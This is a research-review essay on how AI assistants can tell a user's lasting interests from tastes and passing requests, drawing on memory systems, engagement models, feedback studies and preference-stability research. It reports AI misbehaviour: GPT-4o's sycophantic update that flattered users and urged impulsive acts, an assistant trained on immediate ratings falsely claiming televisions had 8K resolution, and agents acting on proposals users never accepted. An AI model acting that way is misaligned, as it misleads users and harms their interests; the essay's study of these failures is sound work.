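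A better solution is to store the proposal with its status, since storing the content alone can make the assistant more likely to act on proposals the user ignored. When the researchers added the text of the proposals to Mem0's notes, the share of ignored proposals that Qwen3.8-Flash carried out rose from 26% to 53%. Adding whether the user had accepted brought it back to 29%. The researchers also built a ledger that lists who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, with checks before consequential actions. For DeepSeek-Flash with the full history, this raised the paired score from 6% to 56%, though the checks may account for much of the gain. In a comparison using MemOS, adding the ledger to similar checks clearly helped DeepSeek-Flash (27% to 44%), but the change for Qwen (36% to 41%) was not statistically significant.

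### Surviving a change of circumstances

Suppose Ruth likes short answers because she reads them on her phone on the train. If she would want longer ones at her desk, the assistant's note should mention the phone. The assistant usually can't test this directly, but it can look for a reason in what she says or wait to see whether the preference recurs in other settings. She asked for a finished translation because the letter had to make the morning post. Without that deadline, she might have wanted to draft it herself, so the assistant shouldn't infer that she generally prefers finished translations.

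A preference that survives such changes may still be only a taste, so the assistant also has to ask whether Ruth has a stake in it. The benchmarks and systems above only separate lasting wants from passing ones, or general arrangements from limited ones, so their results provide little evidence about whether an assistant can recognize a durable interest.

### Six messages from Ruth

| Ruth's message | Note | Scope | Expiry |
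|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate this letter, please. It has to go out in the morning." | None | This letter | When the translation is finished |
| "From now on, keep answers short unless I ask for more." | Taste: short answers | All tasks, unless she asks for more | None, until she changes it |
| "I've enrolled on a course. I want to talk to my mother's family in Italian by next summer." | Durable interest: speaking Italian with her family | Italian, and plans that affect it | None, but review the goal next summer |
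| "Until my exam on 12 June, correct every mistake in my Italian." | Temporary instruction: correct every mistake | Italian that she writes | After the exam |
| "Just the Italian, please." | None yet | This translation | End of the conversation |
| "Now do the second page", after the assistant offers to add a grammar note to every translation from now on | Assistant's proposal, unconfirmed | This letter | End of the conversation, unless she confirms it |

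Even with the note about short answers, the assistant shouldn't leave out critical information, as the models in Cahyono's generator example did. The exception "unless I ask for more" doesn't help when Ruth doesn't know there is something to ask for.

The exam instruction doesn't fit any of the three layers. It covers many occasions, so it isn't a momentary request, and Ruth may dislike being corrected, so it isn't a taste. It serves her interest in Italian but will end long before that interest does. An assistant would handle the instruction badly if it recorded only a layer, but could handle it well by recording its scope and expiry, without assigning it to a layer. This somewhat favours a single learner with well-labelled notes.

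When Ruth says "Just the Italian, please," she may want this letter translated without commentary, every translation without commentary, or no more lessons of any kind. The assistant should drop the commentary now. If she says the same about her next two letters, it could write a note that covers translations. Her words wouldn't justify deleting her interest in Italian.

"Now do the second page" is ambiguous in another way. She may have welcomed the offer of grammar notes, or she may have read only the translation. The assistant could reasonably add a grammar note to the second page, since she carried on without objecting, but she hasn't agreed to one in every future translation.

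### When asking is cheaper than guessing

A question could settle either ambiguous message, but it would take up some of Ruth's attention. Let *p* be the chance that she means the preference to be general. Storing it wrongly costs *W* in total, failing to store a real preference costs *R*, and asking costs *a*. The expected cost is then (1 − *p*)*W* if the assistant stores the preference and *pR* if it doesn't. Assuming that she gives a clear answer, asking is cheapest when

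$$a<\min\{(1-p)W,\;pR\}$$

Suppose a question causes 1 unit of inconvenience, a wrong note 4 and a missed preference 2. Asking is then worthwhile only if *p* is between 0.5 and 0.75. With "Just the Italian, please", a missed preference probably causes just 1 unit, because Ruth would only have to repeat herself once, so asking would be no better than waiting, whatever the value of *p*.

A wrong note does more harm when it affects many later answers, and a wrongly stored trait can do harm long after the conversation that produced it. Doubtful notes can also make good ones harder to find. As Zhou and colleagues enlarged their rule library from 47 to 497 rules, the share of applicable rules the system found fell from 93% to 80%.

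A mistaken note does the most harm when it authorizes an action. In another of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, an assistant had once offered to book campsites automatically, but the user had never accepted. The assistant later had to decide whether to pay a non-refundable $95 deposit. Here it can wait to ask the user until it is about to pay, because the occasion might never arise.

Current agents both ask unnecessary questions and act when they shouldn't. Turning on memory in Hermes with Qwen cut unnecessary requests for confirmation by 24 percentage points, but the agent also carried out ignored proposals more often, by 14 points. With DeepSeek-Flash, Hermes had a redundant confirmation rate of 68% even with memory on. These figures don't measure how much unnecessary questions bother people, so a designer still has to estimate *a*.

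The assistant can also act and state its assumption: "I've left out the grammar notes. Tell me if you want them back." Ruth can then ignore the remark or correct the assistant in a few words. When Chen and colleagues asked people to judge what an assistant should do, most disagreements were about whether it could act on an unconfirmed arrangement if it disclosed the assumption. Doing so seems fine for the layout of a translation, but not for a deposit Ruth can't get back.

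## Choosing the evidence for each layer

Months of Ruth's choices are a good guide to whether she likes short answers. But they could mislead her assistant about her interest in Italian, because she has chosen a finished translation every week.

Evidence helps distinguish two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose Ruth would ask for a finished translation in 90% of weeks if she still cared about learning Italian, and in 95% if she had given up. An assistant that is 80% confident she cares should drop to about 79% after one such request. If she asks every week for a year and the assistant treats the 52 requests as independent observations, its confidence falls to 19%. That would be a mistake if the requests all had the same cause, such as letters that always arrive at the last minute, because the later requests would add almost nothing to the first. If the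 assistant counts each one separately anyway, this weak evidence can outweigh the one time Ruth explained her plans.

### Two selves and one record of behaviour

Social media companies face this problem on a larger scale, since they mostly learn what people want from what people do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away.

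The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at posts one at a time. Each post has an average value *v* to the reflective self while she still wants more, and looking at it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self ignores *W*. With probability *p*, a post tempts the impulsive self to continue, and the user moves on to the next post whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

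A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and each post brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that, the user can leave only when a post fails to hook her. She sees at least one unwanted post with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average. Each of these costs her *W*. Her expected benefit *B* and the expected number of posts *T* are then

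$$B=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self can foresee this, and she stays away if *B* is negative. The table shows what happens when the platform makes its posts harder to resist but no better, with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Chance that a post hooks the user | Posts viewed | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
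| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that measured only time spent would see steady improvement until the user left. It also couldn't tell whether she was viewing more posts because they hooked her or because they held her real interest. If posts never hooked her but held her real interest for longer, with *q* at 8/9, she would also view nine posts, but her benefit would be 18 instead of 6.

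People can also spend longer on something because it is less useful. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant could similarly mistake Ruth's six follow-up questions about the subjunctive for enthusiasm, when she asked them only because its first explanation was unclear.

In the model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit when no option is very hard to resist and all options have roughly the same value per item. Many tastes come close to meeting these conditions. Ruth doesn't find three-line answers hard to resist, and on most questions they serve her about as well as ten-line ones, so her repeated choices between them are decent evidence of what she likes. Her choices are weaker evidence of her interest in Italian, because a finished translation is always tempting at the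 end of a long day.

The model assumes that only the reflective self's benefit counts. Someone who agreed with Heathwood that passing attractions count towards welfare would add the impulsive self's enjoyment, and the decline in the table would be smaller. Tempting things can also be good for the reflective self in this model. If a post's value in the example were 3 + *p* instead of 3, so that more tempting posts were also somewhat better, her benefit would peak at about 11.5 when *p* was 0.55.

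### How much foresight it takes to steer a system

A user who knows that a system learns from her behaviour could change her behaviour to teach it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead she would have to plan. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self determines for how long. The system offers whatever it predicts will bring the most engagement over time.

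Suppose the choice is between a tempting item worth *r*ₐ to the user and a better one worth *r*ᵦ that holds her for less time. Enough other people like the tempting item for the system to offer it by default. Let *γ* be the weight she gives to the next interaction relative to this one. Accepting the tempting item every time is worth *r*ₐ/(1 − *γ*). Refusing it once, and getting the better item from then on, is worth *γr*ᵦ/(1 − *γ*). Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if *γ* is greater than *r*ₐ/*r*ᵦ. In terms of her planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), the condition is

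$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

If the two items are worth 8 and 10, the user has to look about five interactions ahead. If they are worth 9 and 10, she has to look ten ahead, although she also has less to gain. A user who doesn't look that far ahead keeps accepting the tempting item, and the system keeps offering it.

Shirali also finds that this is easier when the user can send a signal that slightly reduces her own payoff. Suppose she can click a button to show that she doesn't want an item, which reduces her payoff by 1, and the better item keeps her engaged half as long as the tempting one. With values of 8 and 10, the horizon she needs falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because she can show what she wants without refusing the tempting item every time.

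The calculation assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system knows how each type of user behaves. Ruth may not know how much a finished translation sets back her Italian, but she can type that she is trying to learn, which is a better signal than pressing a button. If the assistant learned only from which answers she accepted, she would have to turn down translations she needed to show it the same thing.

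### Engagement against stated wants

These models show that people's behaviour can differ from what they want on reflection, but not how often it does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this difference on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's personalized feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, including replies and time spent on a tweet. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

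Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had picked for engagement, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. The engagement feed also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking.

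So engagement was a passable guide to what people said they wanted, except on a subject that easily provokes them. That fits the two-selves model fairly well, but the differences in stated preference are small. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users, and people may have tired of answering questions about roughly twenty tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by the stated answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The re-ranking drew on only about twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones from opponents.

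Even so, stated wants aren't necessarily evidence of someone's interests. The question "Do you want to see more tweets like this one?" is about taste. A local politician with a stake in understanding her opponents could still answer no to every tweet they wrote.

### Ratings given before the outcome

Assistants get many of their signals from ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

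OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed.

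Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. The users' approval was probably accurate evidence that they liked the answers, but it was poor evidence of how encouragement would affect someone thinking of quitting a job or stopping treatment.

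Thumbs ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If Ruth gives one to a translation with the wrong date, the assistant learns something about that request but very little about how to respond to her plans.

One remedy is to ask people to rate advice after they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict the outcome, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. Training on immediate ratings can therefore reward an assistant for raising false hopes, and waiting for the outcome removes that reward.

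The experiment tested this with shopping assistants that could see every product's features. Customers could not see the features, and each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. In one version of the training, simulated customers gave feedback straight after deciding what to buy. In the other, they first learned whether the product met their requirement. A larger language model simulated the customers and the outcomes, so the training used no ratings from real people. With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

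Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two resulting assistants. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
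| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Objective benefit is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. One assistant was much worse than the other, but the immediate ratings barely showed it. Immediate ratings correlated with objective benefit for the assistant trained on hindsight, but did not correlate significantly for the other. This suggests that immediate ratings are more trustworthy when the assistant hasn't been trained to maximize them.

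In this study, hindsight was a single fact about a product, given within the same session, and the researchers had assigned the requirements. The results therefore apply best to requests whose outcome soon becomes clear. Ruth can tell within a week or two whether her letter secured the flat in Turin, but she may need a year to tell whether all those finished translations held back her Italian.

### Asking people to choose with a goal in mind

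Asking a different question can also change people's ratings, even without a delay. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies people who ask language models to settle personal questions, such as whether a text message means a friend is upset. A less oracular answer would offer several readings of the message and leave the judgement to the user. The researchers trained four small models to answer more like this, then showed 198 people pairs of answers from before and after the training.

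When people simply chose the answer they preferred, they picked the less oracular one 46% of the time. Another group, who chose as if they wanted to reason about the situation and interpret it themselves, picked it 53% of the time. Both results differ significantly, but only slightly, from an even split. They show that a preference depends partly on the goal people have in mind when they state it. If Ruth rates a translation while worrying about the post, she is probably rating how well it solves that evening's problem. The study doesn't show what people want in the long run, because the researchers gave the second group its goal and nobody had to live with the answers.

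Models also make assumptions about people's goals. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues had models decide, before answering, whether the user wanted a fast answer, self-discovery or learning. Three commercial models assumed a fast answer in 49% to 58% of cases, and four smaller open models did so in at most 8%. The users weren't available to confirm which assumptions were right. Telling a model that the user wanted to figure the matter out made its answers less oracular, but a general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals had no significant effect on this. So a designer who wants the assistant to support Ruth's Italian would probably do better to tell it her actual goal than to tell it to care about people's goals.

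### When descriptions teach more than instructions

Ruth can tell the assistant what to do ("translate this letter") or what she values ("I want to be able to write to my family"). Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each kind of statement is more useful. In their example, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as being green or spotted. An instruction names one mushroom to pick, and if it isn't there, the tourist picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "spotted is worth +1".

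Let *P* be how well the tourist does in the present patch after hearing the statement, and *F* how well the tourist does on average in later patches. If the tourist will make *H* choices in total, the statement's average value is

$$U=\frac{1}{H}P+\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)F$$

Instructions tend to have a high *P* and descriptions a high *F*. Comparing the two gives the point at which a description becomes more useful:

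$$H>1+\frac{P_{\text{instruction}}-P_{\text{description}}}{F_{\text{description}}-F_{\text{instruction}}}$$

Suppose Ruth's instruction to translate the letter is worth 10 tonight but only 2 on each later occasion, when she may bring an essay or a recipe. Her statement that she wants to write to her family herself is worth 7 tonight and 6 on each later occasion. The statement is then worth more in total if *H*, the number of times the assistant will help her, is greater than 1 + 3/4, which means at least twice.

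People seem to follow this logic. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants advise 28 tourists each by choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. The participants mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions to those who would go on to others.

So a listener can learn something from the form of a statement. Someone who gives an instruction is probably thinking about the present, so the listener shouldn't generalize much from it. A simulated listener that used the participants' statements to infer both the guide's values and how far ahead the guide was thinking scored 0.94 on later patches. One that took the statements literally scored 0.79, and two that assumed the guide always thought a fixed distance ahead scored 0.83 and 0.91.

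The result gives some support to the single learner described by Lu and colleagues. The learner doesn't need a separate store for requests if it can infer from "translate this letter" that Ruth is talking about tonight. But the guides knew exactly what every feature was worth and had to choose one statement from a short menu, whereas Ruth may not be sure what she values and has no reason to mention it on most evenings.

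### The trouble with reflective reports

Reflective reports would be excellent evidence of people's interests if people gave them often and accurately, but they are rare. Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom observe stated preferences, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys provide orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does. An assistant could ask more questions, but each one takes some of the user's attention.

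The reports may also be wrong, even if the person would give the same answer next month. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people how they used AI for personal matters, then analysed 140,834 messages from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Only 12 people correctly named their most frequent use. The errors mostly made people look more independent than they were. People sometimes listed among their top three a use that left the judgement to them, such as exploring possible approaches. In 40% of these cases, it was actually among their bottom three. The figure was 12% for uses that treated the AI as an oracle.

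Some of this may be self-flattery and some poor memory, and the study can't separate them. The language model that sorted the messages also made some mistakes. But the bias is a problem for any assistant that relies on self-description. Ruth could sincerely report that she usually tries a translation before asking for help, even though her history shows that she hardly ever does.

Showing people their own records might help. After seeing an analysis of their history, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to rely on it less as an oracle. But the analysis described oracular use to them as "Tell me what to think or do", which few people would be proud of. An assistant could more neutrally show Ruth her last ten letters and ask which, if any, she would have liked to try herself.

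Researchers have also begun to collect feedback over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompts the user for a rating after a conversation about a consequential topic such as travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows the old conversation and prompts the user for a new rating. It stores browsing history on the user's computer and shares the part between the two ratings only with the user's permission.

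Eight people used it for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and got second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours later. People changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of them. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned that the policy no longer existed.

With eight participants, this is only a trial of the method. The fall in trust was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), and it was one of five comparisons. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and the extension missed anything people did on their phones. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice. The repeated surveys may also have changed the answers, since one participant said they had made her more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with her. Railton's warning about asking people for their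 preferences applies here too.

Even so, a few good reports can make a lot of behavioural data more useful. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn what engagement means on a given platform, not to replace engagement as a measure. A platform could ask a sample of users how worthwhile their last session was and compare their answers with the session's length. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the platform should stop treating time spent as success. Ruth's assistant could ask her every month or two whether it is helping with Italian in the way she wants. If she says she only asks for finished translations when she is in a hurry, the assistant can discount dozens of past requests at once.

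A single learner could use all this evidence if it had realistic estimates of how likely each kind of behaviour is under each want. In the two-selves model, session length alone can't provide those estimates, because a nine-post session can result from real interest or from posts that are hard to resist. So the case for giving the layers different evidence is fairly strong, but each layer doesn't necessarily need its own learner.

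| Layer | Best evidence | Worst evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable interest | What the person says about her plans and her reasons, checked now and then against months of behaviour | Time spent, and quick ratings of single answers | Concluding that Ruth has given up Italian because she keeps asking for finished translations |
| Personal taste | Repeated choices between similar options when little else is at stake, and explicit standing instructions | One choice made in a hurry, or a flattering self-description | Writing long answers because Ruth once called herself a careful reader |
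| Momentary request | The words of the message and its circumstances, then whether the result did its job | Old notes about other occasions | Giving Ruth a grammar lesson when she has a letter to post |

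## How long interests, tastes and passing wants last

Suppose Ruth's assistant asks her every month or two how much her Italian matters to her, and she says 9 out of 10 in January and 7 in March. She may care less than she did (drift), or she may care as much as before but have answered just after a dull lesson (noise). Two answers from one person can't show which it is, so psychologists ask many people the same question on two or more occasions.

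### Separating drift from noise

Researchers often summarize a retest by its rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's first and second answers. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. If everyone's rating fell by two points, the correlation would still be 1, so researchers report changes in the average separately.

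A correlation of 0.6 between answers given a year apart could mean that people's preferences changed a good deal, if the question measures them perfectly. It could also mean that nobody changed and the question has a reliability of 0.6, so that 60% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people and 40% is random error.

A second retest after a longer interval helps separate drift from noise, because only drift accumulates. In the simplest model, the correlation after *t* years is the reliability multiplied by *s*ᵗ, where *s* is the stability of the preference from one year to the next. If the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.486 after two, *s* is 0.486/0.54 = 0.9, and the reliability is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

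That model implies that the correlation eventually falls to zero, but some differences between people may never fade. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, introduced the Meta-Analytic Stability and Change model, which allows for both a lasting part and a changing part:

$$r_t=\rho\,\bigl[1-c\,(1-s^t)\bigr]$$

Here *ρ* is the reliability, *c* is the share of the real differences that can change, and *s* is now the yearly stability of that share alone. The expected correlation starts at *ρ* and falls towards *ρ*(1 − *c*). Three yearly surveys aren't enough to estimate these three unknowns, because they provide only two different intervals. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) makes a similar point about studies of personality, and adds that about 70% of the reliable differences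 in personality were lasting in Anusic and Schimmack's analysis.

### Self-reports, habits and staged choices

In the largest application of the model to a preference, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of people's risk attitudes and risky behaviour from 579,114 respondents. Mean reliability was 0.61 when people said how willing they were to take risks, but 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. The patterns of change over time looked broadly similar for both.

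The table applies the formula to these two reliabilities, assuming that 30% of the real differences can change and that this part has a yearly stability of 0.8.

| Years between tests | Expected correlation, self-report | Expected correlation, behavioural task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The two columns show the same drift for people's attitudes to risk and for their behaviour. Behaviour looks less lasting than attitudes in the 20-year retests only because its measurements are noisier.

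Bagaïni and colleagues also analysed questions about how often people do something, which had a mean reliability of 0.60, ranging from 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking. A habit can therefore be much better evidence than a staged choice, and Ruth's usual way of asking for answers is more like a habit.

In principle, an assistant could overcome noise by collecting more observations. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* parallel measures, which all capture the same thing equally well and have independent errors:

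$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With *ρ* = 0.25, about five behavioural tasks (4.7) would be needed to reach 0.61 and match one self-report. That is a lot of work for the respondent, because most of the tasks already have many trials, while most self-reports are single questions.

The calculation also assumes that tasks and self-reports measure the same thing. If they did, a single task and a single self-report should correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39, despite the noise in both. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or less between the different kinds of measure. If the correlation is 0.1, using five tasks instead of one would raise it only to about 0.16. The behavioural tasks correlated at 0.20 with one another, which isn't far below the 0.25 that their noise allows. These comparisons are rough, because the averages come from different sets of measures. But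 they suggest that five tasks would measure something fairly well, though not what people mean when they say they like taking risks. An assistant that watched five times as many of Ruth's choices could likewise end up measuring something other than what she means when she describes herself.

### Values, goals and kinds of work

Of the things long-running studies measure, values and life goals are probably the closest to durable interests. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathizers from an average age of 28 to 46. Over each interval of about three and a half years, their scores on four broad groups of values correlated at between 0.48 and 0.69. The other panel covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016. Ratings of helping others and being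 socially and politically active correlated at only 0.35 over two years among people in their early twenties, but at 0.56 over four years among people in their forties.

Average values also changed. The activists' rating of order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Their openness to change fell during their thirties and then returned to its earlier level.

Between 42% and 45% of the variation in the activists' ratings was within individuals, which Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute to personal change. But individual trends over time explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation. The rest of the variation within individuals could be noise or changes that later reversed.

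Major life goals, such as having a family or a successful career, show a similar mixture. In *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife*, Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues (2020) followed 251 people from about age 18 to 40 and found the goals moderately to highly stable, although people on average came to rate them as less important. Earlier studies they cite found correlations of 0.70 to 0.89 over one year at university, and 0.40 to 0.64 over two years in another sample. Atherton and colleagues distinguish such goals from narrower projects, such as doing well in an exam. Ruth's wish to be close to her mother's family resembles a major life goal, but her plan to learn Italian within a year is closer to a project, and could end while the wish behind it continued.

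Vocational interests are likings for kinds of work, such as building things, doing research or helping people. De Fruyt, Crispim and colleagues (2025), in *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents' vocational interests*, summarize an analysis by Low and colleagues that combined 66 long-term studies of these interests. The adjusted correlations between earlier and later measurements were 0.55 to 0.58 from ages 12 to 18, rose to 0.70 in the university years and reached about 0.80 from ages 25 to 30. Schultz, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Vocational interests across 20 years of adulthood*, also found that interests were highly stable, but they changed more in people who had experiences such as losing a job.

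Despite its name, a vocational interest is a taste unless the person makes it part of a plan. It is still more stable than most of the values and goals described above.

### Ideals and tastes

In 2006, single people in a speed-dating study in Berlin rated how much they wanted each of 58 characteristics in a partner. About 13 years later, 204 of them rated the same list again (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023, *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*). The correlation between their earlier and later ratings averaged 0.42 across eight groups of characteristics.

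Driebe and colleagues list earlier retests that found correlations of 0.85 after three weeks, 0.65 after five months and 0.35 to 0.51 after three years. Most of the decline therefore seems to come early, and the correlation after 13 years may be only a little lower than after three. The stability and change model predicts this curve when part of a preference lasts, though these studies used different samples and questions.

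Noise also affects which ideals look most stable. The preference for status and resources had a correlation of 0.47, against 0.40 for creativity. But answers to the creativity questions were less consistent with one another, which suggests more noise. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of its two scales' internal consistencies gives 0.56 for status and 0.59 for creativity, which reverses the order.

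Driebe and colleagues also compared each person's whole pattern of priorities and found a correlation of 0.73. Some of that correlation reflects preferences nearly everyone shares, such as valuing honesty over a nice house. After removing the average pattern, it was 0.53.

Ideals were also less stable among people who had since had a child or were planning one. Their mean correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.54 among the others. This suggests that the same kind of preference can last longer for some people than for others, though it doesn't prove that parenthood changed people's ideals.

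People were poor judges of their own changes. The correlation between how much they thought each ideal had changed and how much their ratings had changed averaged only 0.20, though it was 0.45 for family orientation. They tended to think they now cared less about a partner's status and resources, although their average rating had risen. Noise lowers these correlations, because the difference between two noisy ratings is usually noisier than either. People may also have more insight into other preferences. *Stability of vocational interests* (1988) found that people's own estimates of their stability were related to their measured stability over 4, 8 and 12 years. Still, Ruth's assistant would do better to keep her dated answers about Italian and compare them than to ask her whether she has changed.

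There is less evidence on ordinary tastes. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, studied how consistently people rank paintings and photographs of faces and landscapes. Rankings were most stable in early to middle adulthood, but stability was rather low overall. People may have liked the pictures about equally, which would make their rankings easy to change. Someone who has loved an artist all her life could still rank three of that artist's paintings differently every week. The study also provides little evidence about tastes in music, food or the length of an assistant's answers.

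### Wants that pass and return

This afternoon's hunger is a real want and the best guide to what someone will eat in the next half hour, but in a yearly survey it would be noise. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on how far ahead the assistant has to predict.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered the following week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers told them at which of these times the snack would arrive, then let everyone choose again when it did.

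| Hungry when choosing ahead | Hungry when snack arrives | Chose unhealthy snack ahead | Switched from healthy to unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 82% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 82% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 69% |
| No | No | 26% | 62% |

The last column counts only people who had first picked a healthy snack. In the top row that was just 11 people.

When people chose a snack for the following week, they considered how hungry they would be then, but their current hunger also influenced them. Among those who would get the snack after lunch, 44% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. An assistant should therefore be careful about relying on what people say when they make plans. If Ruth sets her goals for the year just after a wonderful evening with her Italian cousins, she may commit to more lessons than she will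 want in February.

Across the four groups, about seven in ten of those who had chosen a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one, while only about one in twenty switched the other way. Random error can't explain this, because it should produce changes in both directions.

Read and van Leeuwen explain this by the extra weight people give to the present. In their example, a virtuous option is worth 25 at first and 200 later, and a tempting one is worth 100 at both times. If a person counts anything in the future at half its value, the tempting option wins when they choose for right now, by 150 (100 + 50) to 125 (25 + 100). When they choose in advance, all four values are halved, so the virtuous option wins by 112.5 (12.5 + 100) to 100 (50 + 50).

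Someone like this changes her choice even though what she values hasn't changed. Every week for years, Ruth could sincerely plan to draft the next week's letter herself, then ask for a finished translation when the evening comes. These momentary requests would form a pattern as stable as many of her tastes.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Distinguishing drift from noise assumes that a person's answers vary around an underlying preference. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made preference and build one when asked, so the method of asking affects the result. For example, people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second.

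In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered far more than students with low ones. If an irrelevant number can change what people will pay, an assistant's wording might partly create the preference it records. Ruth could say yes to "Would you like a short answer?" and also to "Would you like the full explanation?"

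The same experiment suggests a limit to this objection. The students' prices were arbitrary, but nearly all of them would pay more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) also repeated the procedure with common goods and found only very weak effects of the irrelevant number. And ratings of an ideal partner correlated at 0.42 after 13 years, which we wouldn't expect if people invented all their preferences from whatever was in front of them. Part of that correlation could come from people constructing their answers in the same way each time. But a stable way of constructing preferences may be as useful as stored preferences for predicting what Ruth will want.

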